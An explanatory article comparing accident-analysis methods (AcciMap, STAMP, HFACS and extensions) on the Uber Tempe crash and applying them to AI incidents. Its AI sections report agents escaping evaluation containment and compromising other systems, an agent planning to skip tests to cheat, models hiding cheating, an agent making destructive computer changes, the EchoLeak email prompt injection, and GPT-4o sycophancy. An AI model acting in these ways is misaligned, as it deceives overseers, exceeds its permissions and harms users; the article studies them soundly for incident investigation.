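AcciMap, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1997, is a diagram of an accident's causes. The analyst first lists everyone who could have influenced the accident, from equipment users up to governments, then places their decisions and failures at the appropriate level and draws arrows between them.

Stanton's AcciMap of Tempe has eight levels. The top level lists the lack of international and national standards for testing automated cars. Lower levels show California's regulators revoking Uber's vehicle registrations in a dispute over test permits, and the governor of Arizona encouraging the company to test there instead. Further down, Uber's engineers decide to disable the Volvo safety system, and at a lower level the emergency brakes fail to respond. The AcciMap puts the decision and its physical effect in separate boxes, which solves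 the main problem with the HFACS table.

The diagram also led to recommendations for people outside Uber, including permits for road tests, which the NTSB later urged Arizona to adopt. However, the diagram is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Stanton writes that the governor's decision "may have been" due to expected economic growth, but the diagram shows this possible motive in the same form as the established facts.

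STAMP, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. Each level of a system sets limits on the level below through laws, procedures or commands, and needs feedback on whether those limits are holding. An investigator maps these connections and asks where control was missing, where someone carried it out badly, and where feedback did not arrive.

Stanton's STAMP analysis places the driver, the vehicle's automation, the sensors and the brakes in the same control loop. It can therefore record two separate failures: the car did not brake, and the driver received no warning. At higher levels of the system, Volvo allowed Uber to disable its safety system, and governments had no rules requiring a risk assessment before testing.

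Stanton concluded that the failures were mainly of control, not feedback, but the final report makes feedback look more important. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When the software recognized an emergency, the car did not alert the operator until the one-second hold had ended. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. An analyst using HFACS would classify the earlier arrangement as inadequate supervision, while one using STAMP would identify the information that supervisors needed and were not getting.

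### Why three experts preferred AcciMap

Stanton and fellow human factors researchers Paul Salmon and Guy Walker rated all eight methods. They judged that only AcciMap and STAMP covered every level from equipment to government. AcciMap satisfied six of seven principles about how accidents happen, more than any other method. The only one it didn't satisfy concerns the gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice.

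The experts then used 13 further criteria. HFACS and AcciMap tied on eight of these, including evidence of reliability and validity (medium for both) and ease of use (high for both). They differed on the other five:

| Criterion | HFACS | AcciMap |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to trace influences through the system | Medium | High |
| Suitability for road crashes | Medium | High |
| Time needed | Medium | Low |
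| Tools needed | Medium | Low |
| Built-in list of causes | Yes | No |

Without a built-in list of causes like the one in HFACS, analysts may describe the same cause in different ways, which makes it hard to combine crashes and look for patterns. Stanton chose AcciMap and recommended, first of all, that someone develop a classification scheme for it. So even if AcciMap gives a fuller picture of one accident, HFACS still has an advantage for studying hundreds.

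The ratings are informed opinion, not test results. The seven principles come from Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and Stanton acknowledges that AcciMap's high score may be no surprise. Stanton also produced the example analyses, so the comparison doesn't show whether other investigators would do equally well with each method. It also doesn't show whether AcciMap leads to safer roads. In the experts' favor, they passed over the EAST method, even though the three of them had published a book on it in 2018.

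### Does HFACS explain accidents or only sort them?

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued in 2001 that HFACS treats categorization as analysis and moves human error higher up the organization without explaining it. Harris and Li (2010), in *An Extension of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, accept part of this criticism. Several studies, including their own, have found statistical associations between HFACS levels, but an association between poor supervision and pilot error does not show how one led to the other.

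HFACS-X extends HFACS in two ways. Each organization gets its own HFACS analysis, and an error in one organization can affect another at any level. The investigator also labels each connection with a type of control failure from STAMP.

Harris and Li demonstrate this with the 2002 collision between a Russian airliner and a cargo plane over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. A lone air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Their collision-avoidance system then signaled them to climb, while the cargo plane's system signaled its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, who also gave them the wrong position for the other aircraft. In HFACS-X, the controller's unsafe act becomes a precondition in the Russian cockpit, where it reduces the crew's awareness and disrupts their coordination. Standard HFACS would include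 outside influences only at the top level, through the airline's management.

HFACS-X could also improve the coding of the Tempe crash, because Harris and Li allow a unit within an organization to have its own analysis. Analysts would then code disabling the Volvo's automatic braking as a decision error by Uber's engineers, not only as an equipment problem. That error became a technological precondition for the test operator.

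The control labels are a less convincing answer to Dekker. "Inadequate control action" is another category, and an investigator who writes it on an arrow still has to show that the control would have worked. Harris and Li also acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether different people would choose the same labels.

Mendonca's *Extending HFACS Beyond the Organizational Boundary* proposes a fifth level, above the organizational one, for state safety oversight and applies it to the crash of VoePass Flight 2283 in Brazil. The new level's five categories are governance, capability and resources, certification and regulatory control, surveillance and risk management, and intervention to resolve safety problems. The analysis found state-level influences in surveillance, regulatory intervention and the follow-up of known deficiencies. Arizona's lack of an approval process would fit under certification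 and regulatory control.

Mendonca does not assume that weak oversight directly causes accidents, and the Tempe crash supports that caution. California's permits required trained operators who actively monitored the car, but Uber already had a three-week training program, a rule requiring operators to monitor the road and a ban on phones. A similar permit in Arizona might have changed little unless officials also checked whether Uber enforced its own rules. Investigators can record weak oversight at a fifth level, but they still need evidence that stronger oversight would have made a difference.

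### When software fails and nobody makes an error

At Tempe, the operator's phone use was an obvious unsafe act from which to start an HFACS analysis. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) describes an incident with no such obvious act. The central monitoring system in a heart intensive care unit lost its server connection twice in one day, at around 11 am and 1 pm. During the outages it neither displayed nor stored patients' data. Staff discovered this at 4 pm, when they tried to review the recordings. A trained user followed the restart instructions, but the system froze, and the IT department had to restart the main computer. The investigation found no confirmed harm to patients.

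Jabin coded the incident with the healthcare version of HFACS and found no unsafe acts. The preconditions were that the system gave poor feedback, many patients depended on one central system, and staff did not know it had failed. At the supervisory level, nobody monitored whether the system was working, and the hospital relied on staff to notice a failure. The organizational causes were a lack of backup equipment, a division between clinical and IT staff, and restart instructions that did not cover a frozen system.

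This result is useful to a hospital that might otherwise have blamed the person who tried to restart the system. It also shows that an HFACS analysis can leave a level empty, which Ko and colleagues' method did not allow. But Jabin was the sole author and worked from one short incident report. Staff took five hours to discover the first outage, and another coder might have called that an error of attention. Several codes also rest on the single fact that the system had no automatic alert.

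Jabin applied four other frameworks to the incident, and all four identified the system rather than the staff as the main problem. One of them, a classification designed for health IT, recorded the lost server connection and the failed restart as separate technical failures. The HFACS coding covers the conditions that made the outage dangerous and hard to fix, but does not record the lost connection itself as a failure. The incident report gave no cause for the disconnection, so none of the five frameworks explains it.

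## Can HFACS be used on incidents caused by AI agents and chatbots?

An investigator can use HFACS on these incidents, but must first decide whether the AI is equipment or an operator. If it is equipment, its failures are preconditions, under "technological environment". If it is an operator, it can commit unsafe acts, and the people who built and deployed it become its supervisors and managers. The two upper levels are probably the most useful part of HFACS for AI companies, but outsiders can rarely fill them in because they don't know how a company decided to release a model.

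No published study appears to have coded a large set of AI incidents with HFACS. Research that combines HFACS and AI has mostly used AI to do the coding. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025), for instance, is about training a language model to code aviation accidents.

### Equipment or operator?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked to connect to a computer on his network. He walked away, and the agent made changes that left the computer unusable. Under HFACS, the unsafe act is Shlegeris leaving the agent unattended if the agent counts as equipment. If it counts as the operator, the unsafe act is the changes it made, and his absence is inadequate supervision.

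Coding the AI as equipment makes different kinds of AI failure look the same. An agent that misread its instructions, one that obeyed a stranger's email and one that ignored a rule would all count as technological environment. The Tempe coding similarly combined a perception failure with an engineering decision. Coding the AI as equipment also leaves a human at the lowest level, where blame tends to fall. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) calls the Uber operator a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails.

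Coding the AI as an operator can hide the people behind it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms, labels incidents by what the report presents as the main cause. The label is AI for 699 incidents, humans for 281 and something else for eight. A reader could conclude from those totals that people were mostly not at fault, although people built and released all of those systems. HFACS is less misleading, provided the investigator also examines the upper levels. Some of the human preconditions have rough equivalents in an AI agent, such as limited memory or poor coordination with other agents, but illness and turning up unfit for work do not.

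Investigators could use the three autonomy levels in the AI Incident Database to decide whether to treat a system as an operator or as equipment. A system would be an operator if it acts alone or while a human watches, and equipment if it only makes suggestions that a human chooses to follow. Uber's software would be an operator under this rule. The rule works less well for a chatbot that gives harmful advice, because it would class the chatbot as equipment even though the advice is what went wrong. HFACS-X, Harris and Li's extension, could handle this case because it allows one party's unsafe act to be another's precondition. The chatbot's bad advice would be an unsafe act in its own analysis and a technological precondition in the user's.

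### Can a model commit a violation?

Shappell and Wiegmann define a violation as willful disregard of the rules, and nobody knows how to establish that a model has a will. Still, some recent AI behavior looks a lot like a violation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation chained several exploits to escape containment and compromised another company's live systems. Ezell and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI agent that wrote out a plan to cheat on a coding evaluation by skipping the tests.

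A written plan is useful evidence, but a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behavior. An agent that wrote no plan may therefore still have broken the rule deliberately.

Ezell and colleagues have no category for violations. The closest is a decision-making error in which the agent prioritizes the wrong goal, for example by following the user's instructions over the developer's. They define such errors by what the agent observably does and make no claim about its mental state.

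This avoids a philosophical problem but loses a distinction that helps in choosing a fix. An agent that never received a rule needs better instructions, while one that received the rule, repeated it and then broke it needs different training or less access. An investigator with full logs could tell the two cases apart without deciding whether the model has a will. The US military's term "known deviation" would suit the second case better than "violation", although the military code also requires that the person did not intend the bad outcome.

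The idea of a routine violation is easier to apply to AI because it depends on what the people in charge tolerate. If a developer's staff repeatedly see an agent skip tests and release it anyway, the investigator should examine the developer.

### A framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS as an example of how aviation classifies causes, then build their own scheme from three types of factor.

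| Type | Parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | Users reward agreeable answers over correct ones |
| Contextual factors | Task definition, tools, information | A usage limit stops a customer service agent from reading an order history |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action | A coding agent overlooks part of the existing code |

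The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and scaffolding is the code that connects the model to its tools and the user. Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain, like unsafe acts in HFACS, and arise from the other two types.

The four kinds of cognitive error follow the order in which an agent works. Suppose a coding agent has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code that does part of the job (observation), or fail to understand that subscribers need to be billed every month (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out error-handling code (action). HFACS has rough counterparts for three of these in its perceptual, decision and skill-based errors, but no separate category for misunderstanding.

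Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could then reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Security researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to catch the malicious input or the harmful output, and the contextual factor was the email itself. For the cognitive error, Ezell and colleagues can only suggest that Copilot either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway.

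To find out which, investigators would need records that the public doesn't have:

- Activity logs would show the email, the prompts, the model's written reasoning and its outputs.
- System documentation would show which version was running and what had recently changed, including Microsoft's defenses before and after the fix.
- Tool records would show what the agent could reach and what it did there.

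These records may not be kept for long. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and had agreed with some approved customers to store nothing. They recommend keeping full logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes likely.

The scheme omits most of what HFACS covers at its upper two levels. Its appendix lists 46 possible causes, none of which is a failure of supervision, staffing, scheduling or management. Some result from company decisions, such as feedback that trains the model toward the wrong goal, but the list has no place to record who approved that feedback or why nobody checked it. The EchoLeak analysis does not address who at Microsoft judged it safe to let Copilot read email from strangers. Ezell and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, so an investigator could add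 the two upper levels of HFACS to it.

They also allow the same factor to be classified as system, contextual or both, depending on which suggests a better remedy. That flexibility helps in a single investigation, but it would make counts across many incidents unreliable. Coders already disagree about the finer HFACS categories.

### What outsiders can learn about causes

Most AI incident databases work from news reports and voluntary submissions. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) tried to infer technical causes from such reports. Their taxonomy, called Goals, Methods and Failures, starts with the system's purpose, which is nearly always known. Annotators then look up earlier incidents involving similar systems and infer which technology was probably involved and what probably went wrong.

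In a first batch of 41 incidents, annotators assigned an average of 3.8 technical causes to each. They marked 51% of these labels as "potential" and the rest as "known". Making this distinction is an honest way to handle thin evidence, but annotators draw on earlier labels, so an early mistake could spread to later incidents.

In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), Hadan and colleagues analyzed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in another public collection, the AIAAIC repository. They found that poor organizational decisions and failures to comply with the law caused many of the incidents. This doesn't contradict Pittaras and McGregor, because each team could find only the kinds of cause its categories allowed, and Pittaras and McGregor's failure categories are all technical. Hadan and colleagues also warn that their sample underrepresents causes inside companies,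 because developers and the organizations using AI disclose so little. The team usually couldn't see what managers had discussed before a company released a harmful product.

An HFACS study of these databases would face the same limits. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about incidents, including their causes, is unavoidable. News coverage also skews the sample. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that the databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A high count for one company may partly reflect how closely journalists cover it.

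By July 2026 no shared method had emerged. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. They argue that investigators need both technical records and organizational ones, including records of who approved a system and how staff could escalate a concern. An HFACS analysis of management would depend on these organizational records.

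New laws could produce better evidence. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. On the European Commission's reporting template, companies first answer what went wrong and what the likely cause is, then give the definitive root cause in the final report. Neither of the first two questions mentions supervision or management. A company could truthfully answer that a filter missed a malicious email without explaining why it had relied on that filter.

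### Coding the GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

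OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback from users. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". On May 2, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how the company had tested the update and decided to launch it. OpenAI did not use HFACS, and the coding below is original to this reference.

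| What happened | If the model is an operator | If the model is equipment | Where OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive acts | Unsafe act: decision error | Precondition: technological environment | Flattery in both posts, anger and impulsive acts in second post only |
| Training on users' ratings, with other changes, weakened the main check on sycophancy | Supervision: inadequate supervision, for poor training | Precondition: technological environment | First post in outline, second in detail |
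| OpenAI launched although some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off | Supervision: planned inappropriate operations | Unsafe act: decision error | Second post only |
| No pre-launch test measured sycophancy | Organization: operational process | Organization: operational process | Second post only |
| Reviewers did not formally treat personality problems as grounds to block a launch | Organization: operational process | Organization: operational process | Second post only |
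| Any effect of deadlines, staffing or competition | Unknown | Unknown | Neither post |

The launch decision is the hardest to code. It was a poor judgment about conflicting evidence rather than a "failure to correct a known problem", and OpenAI later called it "the wrong call". The "known problem" category has some support, because OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and some testers were uneasy about this version. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The automated tests also looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

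Before May 2, an outside investigator could have coded the model's behavior and a training mistake, but not the launch decision, the missing test or the weak review process. Management would have looked better only because the company had disclosed less. Comparing AI companies by their HFACS codes has the same problem, since the most candid company could appear to be the worst managed.

Even the second post is OpenAI's account of its own mistake. The company calls its technical explanation an early assessment and says only that the changes "may have played a part". In the Tempe investigation, by contrast, the NTSB could check Uber's account against video and vehicle data.

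Ezell and colleagues use the same incident as an example of a system factor. They quote OpenAI on the training changes but do not discuss the decision to launch. Yet several of the remedies OpenAI promised concern that decision. The company said it would let behavior problems block a launch, add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions. HFACS has a clear advantage here because an investigator using its upper levels would examine the part of the company that these remedies would change.

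### Has safety science moved on?

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers rely too heavily on testing and improving individual components, when safety depends on how people and technology interact across the whole system. They say safety science has moved beyond the Swiss cheese model, which HFACS is based on, because the model assumes that failures are random.

One example is an algorithm that US healthcare providers used to decide which high-risk patients should get extra care. It used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because of inequality, less money was spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would introduce it.

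A defender of HFACS could reply that the charge of randomness doesn't apply to it, since each failure in Shappell and Wiegmann's budget-cut example helps cause the next. HFACS also has a reasonable place for most of the six lessons that Kroll and colleagues list from past disasters. For instance, rushed work and bad incentives fit under operational process, and a culture that suppresses bad news fits under organizational climate.

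The lesson that safe components do not guarantee a safe system is harder to fit into HFACS, because every code names something that went wrong with a person, a condition or a decision. An investigator could code the choice to measure healthcare costs as a decision error, but that would mostly be hindsight, and it would explain little about how a reasonable-looking measure interacted with an unequal health system. STAMP suits this kind of accident better, because an analyst can record a missing control without finding a faulty part.

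Barkett and colleagues raise a different problem, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster found that NASA engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights and had come to accept it because nothing terrible had happened. Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this and argue that AI companies have all of them: pressure to release products, false confidence from past success, organizational structures that keep warnings from decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight.

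In HFACS, an act is a violation only if it breaks a rule. If a company gradually relaxes its own standards, its staff can follow every rule while the danger grows. With few outside standards to compare against, an investigator may find nothing to code as a violation. The investigator could code the drift under organizational climate, but only if they know what the standards used to be.

Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, which show how these mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". For example, a company revising its safety policy could be lowering its standards or learning from experience.

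HFACS could help detect drift if investigators coded many events over several years, much as Wiegmann and Shappell found that crew coordination had not improved despite years of training. That would require records of near misses as well as harmful incidents, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. Barkett and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need an accident. Researchers would code successive versions of companies' safety policies to see whether the policies changed after new safety findings or after a competitor's move. They could start now because the policies are already public.
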